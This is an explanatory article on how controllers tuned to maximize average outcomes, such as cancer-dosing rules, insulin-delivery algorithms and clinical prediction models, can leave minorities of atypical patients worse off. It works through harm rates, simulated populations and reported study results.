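# Objectives that serve the average case but harm the tails of a heterogeneous population

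## What does it mean to tune a controller for a population?

A controller is a rule that chooses actions based on the observations so far. The algorithm in an automated insulin pump is a controller that reads a glucose sensor and sets the next dose. A chatbot is also a controller, and its actions are its answers. The people a controller acts on differ in lasting ways, such as how their bodies handle a drug or how easily a flattering answer sways them. Developers usually handle these differences by tuning the controller to do well on average, often over a simulated population. A controller tuned this way can do well on average and still leave a minority worse off than they would be without it.

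One example is AT50, a rule for dosing the drug abiraterone in advanced prostate cancer. Abiraterone holds back drug-sensitive cancer cells but not resistant ones, so under continuous treatment the sensitive cells dwindle and the resistant cells grow without competition. AT50 is meant to maintain that competition by pausing the drug once PSA, a blood marker of tumor burden, falls below half its pretreatment value, and restarting it once PSA returns to the pretreatment value. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, the median time before the cancer progressed was more than double that of a comparison group on continuous treatment.

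In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AT50 on 1,000 simulated patients. Mean progression-free time rose from 15.81 months under continuous treatment, the standard of care, to 29.58 months. Although 54.0% of patients gained more than three months, 28.4% lost more than three months. AT50 harmed 39.9% of the third of patients who started with the lowest fraction of resistant cells, compared with 10.8% of the third who started with the highest. Even in the low-resistance third, the mean rose from 23.92 to 37.28 months, so a doctor who checked only that group's average would have missed the harm.

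AT50's two thresholds are a simple heuristic and were not tuned to maximize an average. Xie and colleagues also trained a controller by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator) to maximize mean progression-free time. It reached a mean of 50.35 months and harmed only 0.2% of patients, so maximizing an average does not necessarily harm many people. But the controller harmed more patients when conditions differed from those in training. With random errors of up to about 20% in the PSA readings, it harmed 14.4%. When the tumors' growth and competition varied from month to month, it harmed 8.9%, even though its mean of 45.74 months was still nearly three times that of continuous treatment.

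### Returns, types and the average objective

An episode is one stretch of treatment or use with one person, and the return is the total reward the controller collects in it. In the cancer simulator, the reward is one point for every month without progression, so the return is the number of progression-free months. A person's type is the lasting traits that decide how they respond. Xie and colleagues define it by how many sensitive and resistant cells the person has at the start, how strongly those cells compete and how fast they grow. The doctor sees only PSA and cannot observe any of these traits.

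Write π for the controller (the literature also says "policy") and c for the type. The average objective is then

J(π) = E_c [ J(π; c) ]

where J(π; c) is the expected return of the controller with a person of type c, and E_c averages over types as they occur in the population. Each person gets one type at the start and keeps it. With a handful of types the formula is a weighted sum: multiply each type's expected return by its share of the population and add up. A type that makes up 2% of patients therefore carries 2% of the weight, however badly those patients do. And because the type is hidden, the controller has to treat two patients with the same history alike, even if one of them needs something quite different.

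Warfarin dosing is a real example of a hidden type. Variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1, together with clinical factors, account for nearly 60% of the variation in the dose of this blood thinner that people need. *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* notes that cardiology and thoracic guidelines do not recommend genetic screening before treatment. Doctors therefore usually choose a dose without knowing the patient's type. The same review describes a large trial in which doctors set warfarin doses on clinical grounds. Patients whose genes made them sensitive to the drug were more likely to bleed, even after adjustment for clinical factors.

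Developers don't have access to the full distribution of types, so they average over a sample. This is often a virtual population, a set of simulated people on whom they train or test the controller. Xie and colleagues built theirs from 32 real patients by picking one patient's fitted starting cell counts at random, then scaling the sensitive and resistant counts up or down by random factors. For insulin controllers, the usual tool is the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests. Its developers generated 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by sampling the parameters of a metabolic model, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

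Such a population can be diverse. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) tests its algorithm on the simulator's 100 virtual adults, whose total daily insulin ranges from 0.33 to 1.22 units per kilogram of body weight, with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The adult with the highest value is more than four standard deviations above the mean but contributes one percent of the weight in an unweighted average over all 100.

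### Harm and the harm rate

Harm here means a worse outcome than the same person would have had under a stated baseline, such as standard care. The harm rate, which statisticians often call the "fraction negatively affected", is the share of people who are worse off in that sense. (Xie and colleagues count a patient as harmed only if the loss exceeds three months.) Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, explain why an average effect cannot replace the harm rate, even within a narrow subgroup. An average effect compares two group means, while the harm rate depends on how each individual would fare under the treatment and under the baseline. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for AT50's low-resistance patients.

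A harm rate quoted without its baseline is close to meaningless, because different baselines can give different, arithmetically correct counts for the same treatment. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest; a drastic one cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% survive. Measured against no treatment, the gentle option harms nobody and the drastic one harms 10%, the patients it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues prefer to compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment, which gives harm rates of 16% for the gentle treatment and 20% for the drastic one.

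Outside a simulator, it is also hard to tell how many people a change harms, because nobody goes through both options. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of an online platform that tests a new design, where half the users click under the old version and half under the new. The change may have affected no one, or it may have stopped half the users from clicking and led the other half to start. The data fit any harm rate from 0 to 50%, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range. Facts about the users can narrow it, since the range within each kind of user may be tighter, but Kallus proves that it shrinks to a single number only in degenerate cases. In simulation, Xie and colleagues could run each virtual patient twice, once on the tested rule and once on continuous treatment, and count those who did worse on the tested rule.

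Singh, Imberg and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of automated insulin delivery systems on glucose control*, used clinic data from 142 Swedish adults with type 1 diabetes who had started automated insulin delivery. Mean time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose by 14.5 percentage points within the first few months. Over the whole follow-up, people who began at 50% gained 19.0 points on average, and people who began at 70% gained 7.2. These are good results, but the averages don't show whether nobody's time in range fell or a fair number of people's did.

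### Bad days and badly served people

Suppose a controller scores +10 in 90% of episodes and −10 in the other 10%, where standard care scores 0. This could happen in at least two ways. Everyone might have a bad episode one time in ten, or one person in ten might have only bad episodes while everyone else has none.

Any statistic computed without grouping the episodes by person is the same in both cases, including the mean (+8) and the average of the worst tenth of episodes (−10). The averages for each person differ. If everyone shares the bad days equally, each person averages +8 and the controller harms nobody over the long run. If the same tenth of people have all the bad days, they average −10, everyone else averages +10, and the harm rate is 10%.

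"Tail" can refer to the worst episodes that could befall anyone or to the people for whom a controller does worst. From here on, it means those people. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) defines this second sense precisely for controllers that must serve many different clients or tasks. It first averages the return within each task and only then ranks the tasks, so a task belongs to the tail because its expected return is low, however lucky or unlucky any single run is.

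Health economists make a similar distinction. YHEC's glossary entry *Stochastic modelling* (2016) defines stochastic uncertainty as random variation in outcomes between otherwise identical people, and heterogeneity as variation that comes from patients' characteristics. *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Analysis*, a report by a task force on medical modeling, also separates the two. However, YHEC's definition of heterogeneity covers observed characteristics, whereas the types at issue here are often unobserved, and unobserved heterogeneity looks just like random variation in the data. Telling them apart requires several episodes from the same person, so a log that records only one session per user or omits user identifiers is not enough.

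For a treatment that each patient undergoes once, even that is impossible outside a simulator. In the basic version of the cancer model, the patient's type and the sequence of treatment decisions determine the whole course of the disease, so the 28.4% whom AT50 harmed are a tail of people in the strict sense. Random errors in the PSA readings add chance, so the 14.4% whom the learned controller harmed may include patients who would have done well with different errors.

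The distinction also matters morally, or at least most people react as if it did. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The expected harm is the same, but much psychological research suggests that people are especially troubled when one person bears all the risk. Similarly, they argue that a policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 feels quite different if all 1,000 come from one identifiable, disadvantaged group than if they are a random sample of the population.

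### A hundred patients and three controllers

In an invented example for comparing controllers, 90 of 100 patients are typical, 8 are sensitive to the treatment and 2 have a rare physiology. The controller has no information about which group a patient is in. Scores are expected returns, so they already average over good and bad days. They are measured relative to standard care, which is set at 0, so a negative score means harm.

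| | Controller A | Controller B | Controller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 typical patients | +10 | +7 | +3 |
| 8 sensitive patients | −5 | +4 | +1 |
| 2 rare patients | −40 | −10 | +1 |
| Mean over all 100 | 7.80 | 6.42 | 2.80 |
| Patients harmed | 10 | 2 | 0 |

For controller A the mean is 0.90 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 − 0.02 × 40 = 7.80, and the other means are calculated the same way. A has the highest mean, so the average objective selects it, even though it harms ten people. Compared with B, controller A gives each typical patient 3 points more, a total gain of 270. It gives each sensitive patient 9 points less and each rare patient 30 less, a total loss of 132. A's lead is large enough that the rare patients' score under A would have to fall from −40 to −109 before B's mean matched it.

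Controller C harms nobody, but it gives typical patients less than a third of the benefit that A does. The table cannot show whether this trade-off is acceptable, because that depends on values as much as on statistics.

The harm rate also leaves out how much each patient is harmed. The ten patients harmed by A lose 120 points in total, and the two rare patients account for 80 of those. A rule under which ten patients each lost half a point would have the same harm rate as A, but few doctors would worry about it. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) calls for attention to the quantity of harm as well as the rate.

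In real use, developers don't have a table sorted by type. They usually look for the missing rows with a subgroup audit, which measures results separately for parts of the population or searches for parts that do badly. Developers who want an alternative to controller A then have three main remedies. A risk-sensitive objective puts extra weight on bad outcomes, for instance by maximizing CVaR (conditional value at risk), the mean over the worst fraction of outcomes. A worst-group objective maximizes the average result of whichever named group does worst, and its standard algorithm is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization). With adaptation to the individual, the controller infers a person's type from their responses and adjusts its actions accordingly.

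## Why can a high average go with harm to a minority?

Controller A has the highest mean in the example above, yet it harms ten patients out of a hundred. At least six mechanisms can produce this pattern, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

### How large a loss an average can absorb

Suppose a change to a controller gives each person in the majority g extra points and costs each person in a minority c points. If the minority makes up a share p of the population, the mean changes by (1 − p)g − pc, so it rises whenever

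c / g < (1 − p) / p

If a change harms 10% of people and helps the rest, the loss per person harmed can be up to 9 times the gain per person helped without lowering the average. The limit rises to 49 times for a minority of 2% and 99 times for a minority of 1%.

In the example, switching from controller C to controller B raises the scores of the 90 typical patients by 4 points each and those of the 8 sensitive patients by 3 points each, a total gain of 384 points. The two rare patients drop from +1 to −10. The mean would have risen even if each of them had lost 190 points instead of 11.

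In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital alert model that predicts, three hours after a patient reaches the emergency department, whether the visit will end in admission. They added laboratory results, which 83% of visits had by then, and compared the updated model with one retrained on the old inputs. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores. The updated model caught more of the admitted patients overall (38.4%, against 35.9% for the retrained model) but far fewer of those without laboratory results (4.2%, against 18.8%). For every admitted patient without results who dropped off the flagged list, about three admitted patients with results joined it. Data from a second hospital showed nearly the same loss for patients without results.

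The update overestimated the untested patients' risk on average. It predicted that 27% of their visits would end in admission, and the retrained model predicted 34%, but only about 23% did. The untested patients ranked lower after the update because other patients now scored higher. When Siddappa and colleagues gave untested patients a separate alert threshold, the catch rate for that group returned to 18.7%, and the overall rate fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%. Most of the overall gain was therefore possible without the loss to untested patients. The study measured alerts rather than health, so it cannot show how many patients were harmed.

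A group's share also affects how a model learns. Most models train by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error. Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, argue that rare cases have little influence on these adjustments, at most p / (1 − p) times that of common cases, where p is the rare cases' share of the data. That bound holds only while a rare case pulls on the parameters no harder than a common one. When training has fully converged, the two groups' pulls cancel, so if they still conflict, members of a 2% minority must on average pull 49 times as hard as members of the majority. With squared error, a stronger pull generally means a larger error.

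Many training runs stop before that point. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on the majority alone, then continued on the full data, of which the minority made up about 3%. The model needed another 469 passes through the data, on average, to approach the full-data solution, although that solution's parameters differed from the majority-only solution's by only 0.6%. They describe a standard training budget as a few hundred passes. The delay may be shorter in ordinary training, which includes the minority from the start, but they prove for linear regression that ordinary training follows a path close to that of majority-only training when the imbalance is strong.

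### One action for people who need different ones

A single controller can treat people differently if it measures how they differ. For example, an insulin pump gives more insulin when glucose is high. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) distinguishes this from genuine heterogeneity, where people with the same measurements respond differently.

Suppose 80 of 100 patients gain 5 points from drug X and lose 5 from drug Y, while the other 20 respond the opposite way. If the controller cannot tell the two groups apart, giving everyone X yields a mean of +3 but harms 20 people, while giving everyone Y yields −3 and harms 80. Standard care harms nobody but gives up the benefit. Changing the weights on the two groups only affects which of these options, or which mixture of them, the controller chooses. A test that revealed each patient's type would let the controller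 give each patient the right drug, so everyone would gain 5 points.

A larger trial would not reveal the types, as in Kallus's example of the redesigned platform. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* points out that the average effect tends toward zero if two groups of equal size respond in opposite ways. A developer could then reasonably conclude that the treatment does nothing.

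Sometimes a planner knows which group a policy harms but has difficulty treating that group differently. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) discusses a program for adolescents that has a positive average effect but makes those of higher socioeconomic status worse off. A planner who maximizes average welfare would enroll everyone. Deciding enrollment by status would avoid the harm, but attributes like status can be sensitive or costly to collect. A similar problem arises when a language model has to give one answer to users with conflicting preferences.

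Li, Wu and Shi (2026) note in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a controller that is optimal on average may be suboptimal for certain individuals. A suboptimal treatment doesn't necessarily harm someone, but the 20 patients in the drug example are harmed because they do worse than they would under standard care.

### The average patient is not the average of the patients

Developers sometimes tune a controller on one typical person instead of a varied population. Suppose the effect of a dose equals the dose times the patient's sensitivity, the target effect is 1, and the error is the squared difference between the effect and the target. Three equally common types of patient have sensitivities of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A dose of 1 gives zero error for a patient with the mean sensitivity, but the errors for the three types are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.167.

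The gap follows from Jensen's inequality. When a loss curve bends upward, the average loss across people who differ is higher than the loss for the average person. With squared error, the difference is the squared dose times the variance in sensitivity, here 1 × 0.167.

Tuning on all three types lowers the best dose to 0.857 and the mean error to 0.143, but leaves two of the three types worse off than the cruder method did. The least sensitive patient's error rises from 0.25 to 0.327 and the middle patient's from 0 to 0.020, while the most sensitive patient's falls from 0.25 to 0.082.

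People differ in many traits at once, so hardly anyone is average in all of them. The classic demonstration is *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), a technical note from the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory. Gilbert Daniels chose ten body measurements useful for designing clothing from data on 4,063 flying personnel. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if his measurement was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. For most measurements, between 25% and 30% of the men were in that range.

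Daniels then applied the ten bands one after another. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest circumference, and 143 of these had an average sleeve length. After five measurements 28 men were left, after nine two, and after ten none. One of the last two men was far from average in other measurements. Daniels checked 100 of his measurements, and 38 lay outside the middle 40% of the population.

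If the ten measurements were unrelated, about one man in 350,000 would fall within bands of this width on all ten. Body measurements are somewhat correlated, which is why 28 men passed the first five steps rather than the six or so expected if the measurements were unrelated. But the correlation was still much too weak for any of the men to be average on all ten.

Daniels counted how many men were average but did not count how many clothes failed to fit. The harm from being far from average depends on how steeply error rises with that distance, and a controller that tolerates these differences may work well even for people who are not average in any respect. When error rises steeply, as in drug dosing, a controller tuned on one average virtual patient is tuned for someone who may not exist.

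### What trial averages hide

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because doctors treat individual patients using evidence from randomized trials, which report average effects. Kravitz, Duan and Braslow (2004) warned in *Evidence-Based Medicine, Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects, and the Trouble with Averages* that the average can conceal "substantial benefits for some, little benefit for many, and harm for a few".

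The harmed group can even be the majority. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) gives a worked example of a treatment that cuts the risk of a bad outcome by a quarter but causes a serious adverse event in 2 of every 1,000 patients per year, or about 1% over five years.

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Change |
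|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of patients, low risk | 2% | 2.5% | +0.5 points |
| 25% of patients, high risk | 30% | 23.5% | −6.5 points |
| All patients | 9% | 7.75% | −1.25 points |

A trial of this treatment would show a benefit, preventing one bad outcome for every 80 patients treated. Yet three quarters of the patients would have been better off without it. The assumed gap in risk is large but plausible. Kent and colleagues report that in large trials, the quarter of patients at highest risk often have 5 to 20 times the event rate of the quarter at lowest risk. One of their real examples is drotrecogin alfa, a drug for severe sepsis. The main trial found lower mortality overall, but only the half of patients with a high initial risk of death benefited, while the others faced a risk of bleeding with no reduction in mortality.

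In *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 reports that used prediction models to look for differences in treatment effect between patients in 162 trials. They judged the differences credible and large enough to affect treatment in 24 reports. In 19 of those, the treatment had worked on average, but the models identified 5% to 67% of participants as having no expected benefit or possibly net harm. The 67% comes from a trial of apixaban, a blood thinner, in cancer patients. The drug roughly halved the rate of blood clots overall, but patients whose initial risk was below 8% had more bleeding and no benefit.

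The 24 reports can't be used to estimate a rate for trials in general, because researchers may choose to analyze trials where they suspect differences. False alarms are also common. Of 41 analyses that modeled the treatment effect directly, 31 reported differences, and Selby and colleagues considered only 10 of those credible. Two teams that analyzed the same trial of dabigatran, another blood thinner, reached opposite conclusions.

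Claims from models based on patients' initial risk were credible much more often. Selby and colleagues rated 20 of 23 credible. Doctors can often calculate this risk from information they already have. When they can, they can at least partly tell what type of patient they are treating, and treating everyone alike ignores that information.

### Types that are missing or scarce

A type that is absent from the tuning population has no weight under any objective. Suppose developers tune on the example population without its two rare patients. Over the remaining 98, controller A has a mean of 8.78 and B has 6.76, so the average objective still selects A. On the full population, a worst-group objective selects C, because C's worst group scores +1. Without the rare patients, it selects B, whose worst remaining group scores +4, and B then harms the rare patients in real use.

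Random samples often miss rare types of patients. Xie and colleagues' virtual population is based on 32 real patients. If a type makes up 2% of patients, a random sample of that size has a 52% chance (0.98 to the power of 32) of including none of them, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. Randomly scaling the sampled patients' cell counts adds variety, but it cannot add a trait that the simulator does not model.

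Azhir and colleagues describe a real patient of this kind, a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. It was trained largely on cases of sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, and it relied heavily on signs this patient lacked, such as positive cultures.

A few examples of a type are better than none, but they give poor estimates. A type that makes up 2% of 1,000 records has only 20 examples. If outcomes vary equally within each group, the average over those 20 has a standard error seven times that of the average over the other 980. If the standard deviation between individuals is 20 points, a type this size that loses 5 points on average would appear to gain about one time in eight.

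Having few examples of a class can also bias a classifier against it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) analyzes classifiers that place their boundary midway between the closest training examples of two classes. A large class usually contains more extreme examples than a small one. If both follow a bell curve, the most extreme of 10,000 examples typically lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 100 about 2.5. The boundary therefore moves toward the small class by half the difference, about 0.7 standard deviations, and the classifier gets more of that class wrong. Discarding examples from the large class until the sizes match largely removes the shift. The overall error rate may barely reflect the harm, since a classifier with a 1% error rate could be wrong about every member of a group that makes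 up 1% of the population.

This effect depends on how the data are distributed. Chaudhuri and colleagues find that when values have a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, extra examples do not push the boundary in this way, and discarding data does not help.

### Users who leave

A group's share can also shrink because the controller serves it badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, gave an early model of this feedback. In each round, the expected number of users from group k is

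λ_k(t + 1) = λ_k(t) · ν(R_k) + b_k

where R_k is the group's average loss under the current model, ν is the fraction of users who stay (which falls as the loss rises), and b_k is the number of newcomers. The developer then retrains on whoever is left, again minimizing the average loss.

Suppose users leave at a rate equal to the error rate R they experience, so that ν = 1 − R. If R stays constant, a group with b newcomers per period settles at b / R users. Two groups with the same b and error rates of 5% and 50% settle at 20b and 2b users. The badly served group then makes up 9% of users instead of half. In the mean, a per-user gain for the majority can now offset a per-user loss 10 times as large for the minority, whereas it could offset only an equal loss if the groups were the same size.

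Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of users that started equal in size, with similarly high accuracy for both. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly fewer users, and retraining then favored the other. After 500 rounds the first group had almost disappeared from the data and had a high error rate, even though a rule accurate for both groups existed throughout. They also proved that an equal split can be unstable whenever improving the fit for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other. They note that no algorithm can control a group's risk once that group has almost vanished from the data.

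They then asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets written in African-American or Standard-American English using an autocomplete system, and to say whether they would keep using it. Combining the answers with the model above, they estimated that 70% of the minority group's users would stay under average-loss training, compared with 85% under a method designed to limit the worst group's loss. These figures come from stated intentions and a simulation, not from users who left. Later theoretical work, such as *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024), also finds that repeated retraining can shrink some groups and widen gaps in loss between groups.

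The feedback only occurs if people notice that the service is bad and can leave. A patient may have no alternative to an insulin pump, and a chatbot user who enjoys harmful flattery has little reason to leave. These people still count in the average, but that does not protect them if the reward counts their approval as success.

### Four faults

The six causes come down to four faults, which call for different corrections.

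| Fault | How it arises | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Each type counts only in proportion to its share | Different weights on outcomes |
| Wrong population | Developers tune on an average patient, miss a type or lose users who leave | A population that matches the people the controller will serve |
| Too little data | The sample contains only a few people of a type | More records from that type |
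| Too little information about the person | The controller cannot tell apart people who need different actions | A test, a question or a longer history |

Faults can occur together. Controller A harms the rare patients both because the average gives them 2% of the weight and because the controller cannot recognize them. When users leave, the objective causes the initial neglect, and the distorted population that remains makes it worse.

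These faults are easy to confuse, particularly the last two. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, 2023) points out that some groups are harder to predict for reasons that more records of the same kind will not fix. Abdominal ultrasound images, for example, are more distorted in obese patients. Hormone levels often predict outcomes better in women than in men, so a dataset without them loses more information about women. In such cases, an algorithm required to perform equally well for every group may do so only by performing worse for everyone else. Better measurements could improve results for the disadvantaged group, but Petersen considers it very difficult at present to identify the cause of a gap reliably.

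### When the average objective harms nobody

If one controller is best for every type, it has the highest mean however the types are weighted. Daniels gives the example of a doorway built for a man of average height, which forces roughly half of all men to stoop, while one built for a height of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% walk through upright. The taller doorway doesn't harm shorter men, so their interests don't conflict with those of taller men.

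The conflict also disappears if the controller can tell the types apart. It can then maximize each type's contribution to the average without affecting the others. As long as standard care is among its options, no type has to end up below the baseline. In the example, using A for typical patients, B for sensitive patients and C for rare patients would give a mean of 9.34, higher than any single controller achieves, and would harm nobody. The developers would still need enough data to learn what suits each type.

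A model can serve a group well even when that group makes up a small share of the training data. Petersen cites cases where a group's representation had little effect on performance, and others where models performed better for groups absent from the data than for well-represented ones. If the same measurements predict the same outcomes in everyone, a model can learn from the majority's records how to predict outcomes for the minority.

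## What happens when treatment controllers meet atypical patients?

A simulator lets developers tune a treatment controller on some virtual patients, test it on others and count how many it harms. Most of the evidence on how well these controllers treat atypical patients therefore comes from simulations of diabetes and cancer.

### How a virtual diabetes patient works

The UVA/Padova simulator represents a person with type 1 diabetes as a set of compartments with glucose and insulin flowing between them. Food moves from the stomach through the gut into the blood, the liver adds glucose of its own, and injected insulin seeps from under the skin into the bloodstream. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulator built on this model. Leaving out exercise, the glucose in the blood plasma, G_p, changes at the rate

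dG_p/dt = liver production + absorption from the gut − use by the brain − loss in urine − k₁G_p + k₂G_t

where G_t is the glucose in the tissues and the last two terms describe the exchange between blood and tissue. The tissues use up glucose at the rate

U = (V₀ + V₁ · I) · G_t / (K + G_t)

where I is the level of insulin. The constant V₁ sets how much insulin speeds up this process, so a patient with a low V₁ needs more insulin after the same meal. A virtual patient is a list of values for constants like these, and the list is the patient's type. The controller never sees it. It has to work from sensor readings, past doses and sometimes meal announcements.

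The full simulator has 300 virtual patients, but many researchers use an open-source version with 30: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Even among these 30, daily insulin needs range from 16 to 68 units.

Some studies use even fewer patients. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, developed a controller that patients can adjust to their own goals. They trained and tested it on three virtual patients, the one of median weight in each age group, and reported the median result over patients and repeated training runs. Three patients may be enough to show that a controller can follow a patient's wishes, but not to show much about how it performs for atypical patients. Someone of median weight may have unusual insulin sensitivity, for the same reason that none of Daniels's airmen was average in all ten measurements. A median over three patients also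 doesn't show how badly the worst one does, because results already below the median can fall much further without changing it.

### One controller per patient

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a separate controller for each of the 30 virtual patients, so one patient's gain could not offset another's loss. Every five minutes, each controller chose an insulin dose based on the previous four hours of glucose readings and doses, without information about meals.

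The comparison was a PID controller, the most common basis for commercial insulin systems. It sets the dose from how far glucose is from a target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. The learned controllers had a lower median glucose risk index (6.50, against 8.86) and a slightly higher median time in range (72.7%, against 71.7%).

Under the learned controller, one virtual patient, adolescent #002, had glucose above 180 mg/dL 97% of the time, compared with a median of 26% over all tests. A safety measure caused this. The reward at each step was the negative of the risk index, so a controller could accumulate less negative reward by letting glucose reach a dangerous extreme, which ended the episode early. To discourage this, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for readings below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Every other virtual patient needs insulin to stay below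 1,000 mg/dL over ten days, but adolescent #002 does not. The controller could therefore avoid the penalty by giving this patient no insulin, and it stopped exploring before it found anything better. Starting from a controller already trained on another patient reduced the time above 180 mg/dL to 39.2%.

The training objective in this case was only the patient's own average return. The safety measure worked for 29 patients because they shared a trait, and it backfired for the one who lacked it. A developer who looked only at the medians over all 30 would have seen an improvement.

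Rare failures were also easy to miss. Fox and colleagues tested controllers adapted from one patient to another in 9,000 simulated ten-day runs, and glucose fell below 5 mg/dL in 20 of them. (The virtual patients did not eat in response to low glucose, as real ones usually would.) The first five random test conditions covered 450 runs, or more than 12 years of simulated treatment, and included no such failure. Even if failures struck at random, a test of that size would find none 37% of the time at the overall rate of 20 in 9,000. The failures did not seem random, because one patient, adult #009, had the highest failure rate across the experiments. A test that left out this patient could easily make a controller look safer than it was.

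Training a controller from scratch required 16.5 years of data per patient, and adapting another patient's controller still required more than two years. A real patient could not wait that long, so in practice a controller has to start from other people's data.

### One training patient, nine strangers

Kwon and colleagues tested how well controllers trained on one person work for others. They used eight algorithms for "safe" reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward while keeping a separate measure of danger below a limit:

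maximize E[Σ γᵗR_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗC_t] ≤ d

Here R_t is the reward at step t, C_t is the cost (high when glucose is dangerous), γ gives later steps slightly less weight, and d is the limit. Both quantities are expectations over the training environment, so the constraint limits average danger for the patients in training but guarantees no such limit for other patients.

The controllers recommended meals and mealtime insulin for three conditions: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. For each condition and age group, Kwon and colleagues trained the controllers on a single virtual patient to mimic scarce data. They then tested each controller for seven simulated days on the other nine patients in that age group.

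| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

PCPO failed even on its training patients, so its small gain means little. The other seven all met Kwon and colleagues' example targets (a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5) on the training patients, but all seven missed both targets on the unseen patients.

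This drop compares unseen patients with the training patients, not with their own results under standard care, so it is not a harm rate. Some of the unseen patients might also be hard for any controller to treat. Training a controller on each of them would show how much of the drop comes from the mismatch and how much from the patients themselves. There is some evidence that the training patients were not unusually easy. Fox and colleagues listed seven virtual patients who were reliably hard to control, and the list includes two of Kwon and colleagues' three training patients, child #001 and adult #001. But the two teams gave their controllers different tasks, and Kwon and colleagues changed some of the simulator's settings.

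Of the four faults in the previous section, the main one here is training on the wrong population. Giving more weight to bad outcomes would not have helped much, because each controller was trained on only one type of patient.

### Filtering out unsafe actions

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter, which they call a predictive shield, that checks the controller's actions during use without changing the controller. At each step, the filter pairs each of the controller's top-ranked insulin doses with every possible meal size, and a separate model predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair. If the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the filter makes that action less likely. If glucose is already below 60, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80, it leaves the choice to the controller, because small prediction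 errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

The prediction model learns several basic patterns of how glucose can change from many virtual patients, then adapts to an individual by finding the mixture of patterns that best fits their recent data. Adapting takes one least-squares calculation and no retraining.

For type 1 diabetes, the filter raised time in range for six of the eight algorithms, by 3.1 to 8.1 points. The other two, CUP and PCPO, each lost about 0.2 points. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but that figure matches only the six that improved, and the average over all eight is 4.5. For type 2 diabetes, the average gain was 7.8 points with a pump and 4.4 without one. Two algorithms gained about 14 points with a pump.

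A simpler filter with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It blocked insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling, forced a correction dose when glucose was above 250 and little insulin was active, and gave carbohydrates when glucose was below 70. Applied to PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, it cut low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and lowered time in range from 78.7% to 73.2%. The predictive filter cut low-glucose events almost as much, to 4.0%, while high-glucose events stayed near 2% and time in range rose to 85.8%.

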